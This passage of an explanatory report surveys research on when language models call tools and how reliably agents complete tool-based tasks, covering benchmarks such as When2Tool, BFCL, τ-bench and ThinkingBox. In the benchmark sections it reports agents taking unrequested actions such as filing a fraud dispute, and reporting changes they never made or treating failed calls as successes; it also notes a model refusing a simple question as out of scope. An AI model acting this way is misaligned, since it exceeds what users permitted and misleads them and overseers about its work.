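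A developer can find out which part is hard by running the same questions twice, once with the model's own description of the situation and once with a correct description written by a person. If the second run is much better, the difficulty is in the description, and a stronger engine won't help. If both runs fail, the problem is the engine or how the model reads its output, and a clearer report, like the named events in pool, may help more than a larger model.

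## Does a model know when it needs a tool?

Every tool call takes time and costs money, and some calls turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model should therefore answer some questions directly and call a tool for others, and developers usually let it choose. Researchers have examined this choice by comparing a model's calls with what it can do unaided, and by searching its internal activations for signs that it is about to fail.

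### When a call is worth making

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the ideal rule as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation, a model should call a tool only if

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > c / v,

where c is the extra cost of the call and v is the value of a right answer, in the same units. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and a call costs 1 cent. The call must then raise the chance of a right answer by more than 0.10.

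If a model is right 95% of the time alone and 92% with the tool, the gain is −0.03, so it shouldn't call the tool even if the call is free. If it is right 15% of the time alone and 45% with the tool, the gain is 0.30, so it should call, although it will still usually be wrong. If it is right 92% of the time alone and 95% with the tool, the gain is 0.03. With a right answer worth 10 cents, that gain is worth only 0.3 cents, less than the call costs, so the model shouldn't call.

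A tool can lower accuracy because the model may misuse it or lose track of the problem as the context grows. The model's chances of being right with and without the tool aren't known in advance, so it has to act on estimates. Suppose a model calls a tool as if it would be right 60% of the time without it and always right with it, when the true figures are 95% and 92%. The call appears to raise accuracy by 40 percentage points but actually lowers it by 3.

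### Need and usefulness

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's need for help separately from a tool's usefulness, because a model may need help that the tool can't give. A model needs help with a question if its unaided answer scores below an acceptable level. A tool is useful for the question if the answer scores higher with the tool than without it. The unaided score limits how much a tool can help, since a model that scores 0.9 out of 1 alone can gain at most 0.1. Need depends only on the model and the question, but usefulness also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

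Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, did worse on problems that call for a calculator when it could use one more often. Wu and colleagues tested it on GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues' version of the GSM8K school math problems with larger numbers. The model solved 14% of the problems when it could call the calculator on a fifth of them, 4% when it could call it on four fifths, and 2% with no limit, when it called it on 97%.

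The study covers six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and one frontier model, GPT-5.5. Each model answered every question without a tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice. One task was to describe people, places and things from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. The scores measure factual accuracy from 0 to 1, and the brackets show how often the model searched:

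| Model | No search | Always search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
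| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Three of the open models searched nearly every time and one never did. When free to choose whether to search, no model did better than it would have by always searching. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing from it.

GPT-5.5 gained only 0.01 from searching on every question, but it would have gained 0.09 by searching only where it helped. It must therefore have lost about 0.08 by searching on the other questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, search likewise improved 44% of poor or middling answers but worsened 32% of good ones.

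The last column overstates what better decisions could achieve. It takes the better of two outcomes for each question after the fact, so a lucky answer counts as a good decision. This matters most for GPT-5.5 because it answered with random sampling, while the open models always picked the most probable token.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models, without mentioning any tool, whether they could answer each question. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, while Llama-3.2-3B's calls were only weakly related to what it had said. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help, and it both overestimated and underestimated its need. When the researchers limited the number of calls, models often exceeded the limit, and they didn't concentrate their calls on the questions where a search helped most.

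### Easy problems and hard ones

Zeng and colleagues looked for the same mistakes in mathematics. They gave each model the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and had it attempt each one eight times without tools. Problems that the model got right at least half the time went into a "simple" group for that model, and the rest into a "complex" group. The model then made eight more attempts at each problem with a Python interpreter, which it could use or ignore:

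| Models | Simple: alone | Simple: with Python | Calls | Complex: alone | Complex: with Python | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four open models trained to use tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.93 |

The frontier group contains GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6. Python lowered their scores by about seven points on the problems they could usually solve and raised them by about 30 on the others. Ideally, the models would have called Python mostly on the complex problems, but they called it almost equally often on both groups.

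The averages combine models with very different results. Python lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 88.6% to 39.4% on its simple problems and from 23.2% to 8.9% on its complex ones. Xue and colleagues' SimpleTIR-7B improved on both groups.

In another test, Zeng and colleagues gave models only tools that had nothing to do with the question. On average, the best models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and the open models did so 62.5% of the time.

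### What the sorting does to the numbers

Eight attempts give only a rough measure of how often a model can solve a problem, and grouping problems by that measure exaggerates both the tool's harm and its benefit. Suppose a model solves every problem exactly half the time, and the tool does nothing. By chance, the model gets four or more of eight attempts right on 64% of the problems. These go into the simple group, with an average score of 61%, and the rest go into the complex group, with an average of 31%. When the model tries again with the useless tool, it scores 50% on both groups, so the tool appears to lower scores by 11 points on simple problems and raise them by 19 on complex ones.

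Most GSM8K problems are much easier or harder than that for a given model, so the distortion in the real data is probably smaller. Averages over the whole test avoid it, because they don't depend on the sorting. Zeng and colleagues give the size of each group, from which these averages follow:

| Model | GSM8K without Python | GSM8K with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 91.8% |
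| GLM-4.6 | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 69.7% |

Five of the six models did worse overall with Python, so the harm on easy problems is real. The row for Claude Haiku 4.5 is hard to believe, because Llama-3.2-3B, a far weaker model, solved 77% of the test unaided by the same calculation. Something probably went wrong with the prompts or the marking in Claude's unaided runs. Leaving Claude out barely changes the pattern in the two groups. Accuracy still falls with Python from 97.6% to 89.1% on simple problems and rises from 15.0% to 41.5% on complex ones. The size of that rise is uncertain. A fairer design would sort the problems by one set of unaided attempts and measure unaided accuracy with another.

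In a much less noisy experiment, Zeng and colleagues had several models attempt problems from GSM8K and the AIME competitions 1,024 times each without tools, enough to estimate the success rate on each problem to within a few percentage points. They then grouped the problems by that rate. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved 20–40% of the time without tools, and hurt it on those it solved more than about 80% of the time. But Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it almost always solved without tools, and often made none on those it solved less than 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also often made no calls on its hardest problems.

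### Rewards that ignore the cost

If a developer rewards only right answers, the cost c in the rule is zero, and even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues argue that outcome-only rewards therefore teach models to overuse tools. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters using the ReTool method and counted their calls on AIME problems during training. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem.

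A rise in calls isn't in itself a sign of waste, because accuracy rises during such training too. Their next experiment is better evidence. They took models that had already gone through this training and continued it with a reward that subtracts 0.05 per call from a right answer. A right answer after six calls then earns 0.70, and one after the maximum of 16 calls earns 0.20, while a wrong answer earns −1. Using Python as often as necessary is therefore still much better than getting the answer wrong. These are the results, with average calls per problem in brackets:

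| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7 billion, calls penalised | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32 billion, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32 billion, calls penalised | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Averaged over the three tests, calls fell by 67% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger, and accuracy changed by about one point. Most of the extra calls had not improved accuracy, much like those that ASPO produced.

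In groups where every attempt was correct, the penalty could have done the same damage as Lin and Xu's bonus for early calls. It didn't, probably because Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any group in which all the attempts are right or all are wrong.

The other remedy uses pairs of answers instead of a reward. Zeng and colleagues collected correct answers to the same GSM8K problems and trained the model to prefer those with at most one call over those with many. Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer calls and ReTool-32B made 83% fewer, while their average accuracy rose by one and three points respectively, though Qwen3-8B lost ten points on AIME 2024, or three problems. Both remedies were tried only on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and only with a Python interpreter.

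### A tool can do harm without a call

GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple GSM8K problems fell by 4.3 points when Python was available, though it made only one call per ten problems. If the calls caused the whole loss, at least four in ten must have led to a wrong answer on a problem the model would otherwise have solved. More likely, having a tool available changes how a model answers even when it doesn't call the tool.

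Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested this directly. They wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects and offered, for each subject, a tool that was related but no use for the question. With a tool that looks up the current weather, for example, a model had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Another model judged the answers:

| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the tool on offer | Called the tool |
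|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Across all six models, the share of right answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama often called the tool needlessly, but Flash-Lite rarely did and still lost three quarters of its right answers. Flash-Lite had correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It responded as if having only a weather tool meant it should answer only weather questions. That would be a reasonable guess in a company's weather assistant, since developers do train models to stay within such roles, but here nobody had told the model to do so.

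The effect doesn't track model size or general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model of 2025, lost a third of its answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. The effect was strongest when the tool's purpose was closest to the question, such as a tool for definite integrals paired with a question about an indefinite integral. Each model answered each question only once per condition, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

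Paturi and colleagues then added a few sentences to the system prompt to tell the model that tools are optional and don't limit which questions it may answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 93.4%, Llama to 83.6% and Flash-Lite to 64.4%. The same text also discouraged some useful calls. On matching questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

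### Telling a model to call less

This trade-off is larger when the prompt explicitly asks for fewer calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, When2Tool, to measure it. Of its 18 kinds of task, 15 need at most one step and three need a chain of three steps. The tasks test calculation, knowledge, or the ability to follow a procedure without mistakes, such as predicting what a program will print. Each kind comes in three levels of difficulty. An easy knowledge question asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks for the year of a treaty that the researchers invented.

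The tests covered four open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two open Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. With a neutral prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two each. It solved about three quarters of these tasks unaided, so most of its calls were unnecessary. The six models solved an average of 69% unaided, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37%, so many of its 864 calls may have been worthwhile.

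A prompt to use tools "only if necessary" changed little. A prompt that called tools expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly cut Qwen3-14B's calls on the whole single-step test from 2,211 to 1,020, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. The model needed many of the calls it dropped. Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones.

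Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped the Qwen models somewhat on easy tasks but made the Llama models much worse. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

### Failing to call

The opposite mistake is just as common in small models. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define need separately for each model. They run the model ten times without tools, and if it gets a question wrong even once, it needs a tool for that question. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it. These are the results on 4,000 arithmetic problems, as shares of all the problems:

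| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

The two middle columns show mistakes, which occurred on between 26.5% (Qwen3-4B) and 54.0% (Llama-3.2-3B) of the problems. Qwen3-8B mainly overused the calculator. The two Llama models failed to call it on about three quarters of the problems where they needed it. On 817 factual questions with a search tool, the models made these mistakes 31–42% of the time, and the balance between the two mistakes changed. Qwen3-8B failed to call the search tool more often than it called it needlessly.

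How a study defines need affects whether it finds missed calls or needless ones. A model that is right 95% of the time on a question gets all ten attempts right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Cheng and colleagues would therefore judge that it needs a tool 40% of the time, while Zeng and colleagues would nearly always put the question among the simple ones. If the model is right only 92% of the time with the tool, the ideal rule agrees with Zeng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues' strict standard inflates the count of missed calls, and Zeng and colleagues' lenient one inflates the count of needless calls. Raising the number of attempts from 10 to 15 increased the average share of arithmetic problems judged to need a tool only from 32% to 35%, so the strict standard alone doesn't account for the missed calls.

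When2Tool's chained tasks show that missed calls can leave tasks unsolved. Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls on 450 three-step tasks and solved 62.4%. When Sun and colleagues steered it towards more calls, it made 1,789 and solved 80.3%. There is less evidence for stronger models, though it includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview's missing calls on the hardest problems and GPT-5.5's missed searches. Schick and colleagues' Toolformer also made far too few calls on one set of questions, although the calls it made were on harder ones.

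### Reading need from a model's activations

If a model makes poor decisions about whether to call a tool, it may lack the information for a better decision, or the information may be present but have too little effect on the output. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, using weights learned from examples. The method requires access to the activations, so all the results that follow are for open models.

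Sun and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They labelled each task by whether the model had failed it without tools, and trained the probe on 900 tasks. They report its quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task the model failed than to a random task it solved. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes scored from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

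They then used the probe to steer the models. If the probe predicted success without a tool, the software began the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it began the reply with a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. The model then continued the reply and could still do the opposite. On average across the six models, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

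The average combines very different results. The three smaller Qwen models lost at most 1.3 points, Qwen3-32B lost 4.0 and Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The probe's choices can't explain Llama-3.3-70B's gain, because the model's accuracy stayed at 88–89% and it made about as many tool calls wherever the researchers set the probe's threshold. Starting the reply with some sentence about tools seems to have been enough.

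On six sets of search questions, Sun and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B made up to 56% fewer searches without losing accuracy, though on one set it made only 6% fewer. They chose the best threshold for each set using the test questions, which biases the results in the method's favor.

Cheng and colleagues trained two probes, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and one to predict whether it would call one, and both often worked. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The two directions partly agreed in some middle layers but were nearly perpendicular at the last token of the final layers, which determine the next token. The same was true of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had correctly predicted the need. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and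 doing.

This evidence is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers trained the first probe on the right answers, so it is bound to be right more often than a model not trained for this decision. That makes the action look responsible for most of the errors. Perpendicular weights also don't prove that the two signals are unrelated, since the activations they measure may rise and fall together. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the need probe is a correlation.

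The evidence for the action probe is stronger, because pushing activations along its direction changed whether the models called a tool. This stopped needless calls or started missing ones in at least 94% of cases, except for Qwen3-8B's missing searches, which it started 66% of the time.

They also let the need probe decide, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one when it didn't. On new arithmetic problems, mismatch fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 14% of the problems, so blocking every call would have cut its mismatch to about 14% without a probe. Llama-3.1-8B needed it for 41%, so blocking every call would have left its mismatch at about 41%, and the probe clearly helped. Lower mismatch doesn't show that the answers improved, because a model may call a needed tool and use it badly.

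Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a model's activations to predict whether a search was needed and whether it would be useful. The need estimator was usually more accurate than the model's own statements. When searches were limited, using them on the questions it ranked highest usually raised scores. With searches allowed for 40% of questions, Gemma-3-27B scored 0.71 instead of 0.67. The usefulness estimator was hardly better than the model's own choices. A model's activations at the start of an answer may reflect what it has learned, but they can hardly contain what a search engine will return.

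### Self-knowledge or visible difficulty?

A probe could predict failure from surface features of the question rather than from anything that resembles self-knowledge. In When2Tool, hard arithmetic has numbers in the billions and hard knowledge questions contain invented names, so a probe that had only learned to detect long numbers and strange names would score well.

As a partial check, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own record of success and failure. At similar numbers of calls, steering with the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy and steering with the second gave 82.2%. The model's own record therefore adds something, but most of the performance remains without it. The second probe had fewer training examples, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers say the test doesn't rule out surface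 cues.

The original probe also predicts failure within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. That isn't decisive either, because each level mixes 15 kinds of task and a probe can learn which kinds the model tends to fail.

The probes perform worse when difficulty is less visible. When Sun and colleagues applied the When2Tool probe to ordinary factual questions without retraining it, AUROC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues' need probe worked well on arithmetic, where a long expression looks hard, but less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little indication of whether a particular model has learned the answer. It still worked to some extent on factual questions, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference between the two tasks. Most likely, the probes detect both visible difficulty and whether the model knows the answer,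 and much of their success on arithmetic comes from visible difficulty.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool doesn't reliably show whether it does. When Cheng and colleagues asked four models, the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B said no to every factual question. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the same kind of question, scored by the probability of a "no", came closer to the probe. With about 0.76 tool calls per task, it brought Qwen3-4B to 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe.

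A sharper test would use questions that one model solves and another fails. Both models see the same text, so if each model's activations predicted its own result better than the other's, the probe would have to be detecting something about the model itself. Whether it does so or detects only how hard the question looks matters little to a developer who wants fewer calls on tasks like those in the training set. It matters more for a short, plainly worded question about an obscure person, where a probe that detects only visible difficulty would lead the model to answer from memory.

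## How reliably do models call tools and handle what comes back?

A model that correctly decides to call a tool can still fail at any later step. Suppose a hotel guest asks a support assistant for a quiet room. The assistant has to pick the booking lookup tool, fill in the right booking reference, read the returned record and use it in a second call that changes the booking. If a call fails, the assistant has to notice and try something else. It also has to stop when the job is done and make no changes that nobody asked for. The simplest tests grade a single call, while the most demanding let an assistant work through a whole request and then check what it has changed.

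### Marking the call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, set out to give function calling a standard test. A model receives a request and some function definitions, and it has to call the right function with the right arguments. Typical tasks are to fetch the current weather or to compute the area of a polygon. For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3), a correct call might be:

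```python
polygon_area(vertices=[[0, 0], [4, 0], [4, 3]])
```

A call fails if it leaves out one of a shape's corners or uses a function for circles instead. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL*, the benchmark has 4,133 items, including multi-turn conversations and requests that no available function can satisfy.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) covers requests where a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that it can't answer. If a user wants a student's grades and the only tool returns names and ID numbers, the model should admit that it can't answer. It fails if it calls an imaginary `get_grades` function or makes up the grades.

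Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives When2Call a 10% weight in an index of how well models choose between fixed options. The index also takes the model's confidence into account. If p is the probability that the model gave its chosen option, and c is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²).

A right choice at 90% confidence earns 99.5 points and a wrong one earns 9.5. At 50% confidence the scores are 87.5 and 37.5, so an unsure model loses fewer points by reporting low confidence. Reporting uncertainty is useful for tool calls because a harness can pass an uncertain request to a person.

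Both benchmarks stop at the call or the decision. A perfectly formed call can still cancel the wrong customer's order.

### Marking what the agent leaves behind

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the benchmark τ-bench in June 2024. A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent has tools that read and change a database. The agent must also follow a written policy on things like refunds. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state it should be in. In a later domain, technical support for mobile phones, the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent must guide the customer through using them.

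Frontier models routinely complete more than 80% of tasks in the older domains, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. A newer domain, a fictional bank, is much harder. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules over 698 documents, which the agent has to search during the conversation. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. An agent that freezes it leaves the wrong record and fails.

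The tasks need 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33, and errors compound over a chain of calls. An agent that had a 99% chance of getting each call right but could not repair mistakes would complete a chain of 33 calls only 72% of the time.

The best model at launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the bank tasks in a single attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. It also made fewer searches, 9.1 per task against 19.4, because its queries were more precise. Sierra reports that weaker models tend to search once at the start and not again, even when the customer brings up something new. Many models also complete the expected actions and then take another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card.

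The τ-bench scores have known flaws. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some of the original tasks are still unsolvable or have more than one right outcome after several rounds of fixes, and the way τ-bench combines its scores makes some models look better than they are. Because τ-bench grades by comparing databases, an agent that does nothing passes any task where the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. Another benchmark in the family, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), tests whether an agent can build a working customer-service agent.

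ThinkingBox, a project led by Microsoft, applies the same idea to 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The quiet-room request is one of its tasks. The customer's opening message leaves out the booking reference, and the simulated customer gives it only when the agent asks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* sets out the records that the task requires:

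| Record | Before | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Booking, special requests | empty | quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines |
| Support ticket, status | open | solved |
| Support ticket, resolution | – | modification completed |

The agent may make its calls in any order and may retry a failed one. It fails if it misses a required change or makes any other change. A second model also checks whether the agent told the customer that the request depends on availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks include this kind of check on the agent's final message.

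### Twenty successes in a row

A company that gives an agent the same kind of request every day needs it to succeed every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. (Pass@k, used earlier, is the chance that at least one does.) If an agent completes a task with probability 0.9 and its attempts are independent, then

pass^20 = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The agent completes twenty runs without a failure only 12% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would have to succeed in about 99.5% of runs.

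Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the ThinkingBox paper, ran 18 models 20 times on each task. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Success per run | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) |
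| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 38 (7.5%) |

(For most models, the paper's headline figures for pass^20 are somewhat higher than these counts, because its formula gives a task passed 19 times out of 20 a credit of 0.95²⁰, or 36%.)

The simple formula greatly underestimates how consistently Claude Opus 5 passes tasks. If the model had a 66.5% chance of passing each run of every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of the 507 tasks, which is effectively none. It actually passed all 20 on nearly half, because its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. It never passed 106 tasks, and its results on the remaining 160 varied between runs. Kimi-K3's results varied on most tasks. It can solve nearly all of them, but few reliably.

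An average is therefore a poor guide to repeated use. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-6 Astra by seven points on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra has almost twice as many tasks that it passes on every run. A company would probably get more from GPT-6 Astra, because the company could test which requests the model handles dependably and leave the others to people. GPT-5.4 suits a setting where someone can check several attempts and pick a good one, which is rarely possible when each attempt changes a live database.

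Performance also depends heavily on the domain. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of retail runs and 8.3% of car insurance runs. The tasks are synthetic versions of real support cases that Microsoft obtained privately, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the tasks represent business work in general.

GPT-5.4-mini plays the simulated customer, and its mistakes add some noise to the results. In an audit, two other models flagged 6.3% of its replies as making up or contradicting facts, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another, so these mistakes may hurt some models more than others.

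### Errors that agents pass over

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average, in 80% of them the agent never recovered from a tool error, a refused action or a lookup that found nothing. Sometimes it carried on as though the action had succeeded. In another 10%, the agent made a valid change to the wrong record or with the wrong value. In 7%, it ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply, and in 3% it gathered the information but never made the change.

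The 80% figure probably overstates how often tool errors cause failure. Runs are sorted in a fixed order with tool errors first, so a run with an unrepaired lookup error and a wrong refund counts only as a tool error. An error in the record also doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Still, the figure fits the behavior of the strongest models, which rarely forget to act and leave an error unrepaired in nearly all their failed runs.

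Failed runs often look successful to someone who sees only the end of the conversation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 85%, the agent ended the conversation normally, without an open question. In 67%, it had also changed at least one record and its last tool call had returned no error. A comparison of databases showed wrong values in 78% of the failed runs and unwanted extra changes in 43%.

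The worst case is an agent that reports a call it never made. In Microsoft's quiet room example, the agent tells the guest that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. ThinkingBox's counts give a rough upper limit on how often the simplest form of this happens. The agent ended normally in 67,763 failed runs, and in 64,586 of those it had called at least one tool that changes records. In the other 3,177 runs, or 4% of the failures, the agent never tried to change anything, though in some of them it may have told the customer that it couldn't help.

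Partly invented reports are harder to count. The 4% excludes an agent that makes one of three necessary changes and reports making all three. Required changes were missing in 25% of the failed runs, but the benchmark doesn't record what the agent told the customer about them. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the final message doesn't affect the result, so an agent can pass even if it misdescribes what it did.

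Invented calls are easy to detect in principle. The harness runs every call, so a developer can compare its log of those calls with the agent's final message. Microsoft advises that agents check the records themselves before they report success.

### The tool-use tax

Offering a working tool can lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call the loss a "tool-use tax" and try to separate it from what the tool contributes. They used GSM8K's school word problems, with a calculator, and HotpotQA's questions, with tools for searching and reading text. GPT-4o-mini had added related but irrelevant sentences to most of the questions. Three models then answered under conditions that add one part of tool use at a time:

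1. The model reasons in plain text.
2. The prompt uses the function-calling format, but there is no tool.
3. The model can call tools, but a stub replaces their output with nothing useful.
4. The tools work normally.

In a separate test, the calculator ignored its input and returned the right answer to the whole problem. These are the scores on the word problems:

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
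|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Call format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls with useless results | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator returns the final answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

For Qwen3-4B, the format lowered the score by 0.6 points and the calling procedure lowered it by 54.2, while running the calculator raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. The two larger models lost 14 to 16 points. On HotpotQA, the three models lost 0.6 to 2.5 points.

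A tool improves results only if the gain from running it exceeds the two losses before it. That never happened in these tests, because the models could already solve most of the problems that the tool seemed to help with. Of the problems that Qwen3-4B solved with a working calculator but not with the stub, it had also solved 90% in plain text. For GPT-4.1-mini the share was 95%. Most of the apparent gain from the calculator therefore made up for losses from the calling procedure. On HotpotQA, the overlap for GPT-4.1-mini was only 56%, but its losses there were also small, so it did about equally well with tools and in plain text.

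The stub condition measures both the calling procedure and the harm of relying on useless results. A working calculator removes that harm, which adds to the measured gain. Both the tax and the gain are therefore probably too large by the same amount, and only their sum is reliable.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures show that the irrelevant sentences don't cause the drop in accuracy with tools, although they present those sentences as the setting in which tools disappoint. On the original word problems, without those sentences, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% in plain text and 51.2% with the calculator. That gap of 40 points is larger than the average of 33, and the other two models also had slightly larger gaps on the original problems.

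The size of the loss also depends on the model and the tool. Five of the frontier models in Zeng and colleagues' test lost only two to ten points on GSM8K when they had Python. A model can write a whole solution as one Python program, but with a calculator it has to split the solution into many small calls, and it can lose track of the solution at each one. In about 50% to 70% of the failures in the tax experiment, the model made too few successful calls to finish the calculation.

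That suggests the models stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier that runs whenever the model tries to give its final answer and decides whether the model must take another step with the tool. On a held-out set of word problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and adding an instruction to reflect after each calculation raised it to 74.9%. Even then, the model did worse than it did without a calculator. The classifier barely helped on HotpotQA.

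### Useless and misleading results

The stub condition also tests how models handle a broken tool. GPT-4.1-mini solved 87% of the school word problems when it had the call format but no tool, and 49% when it had the broken calculator. If it had recognised that the calculator's output was useless and done the arithmetic itself, it should have scored about the same in both conditions.

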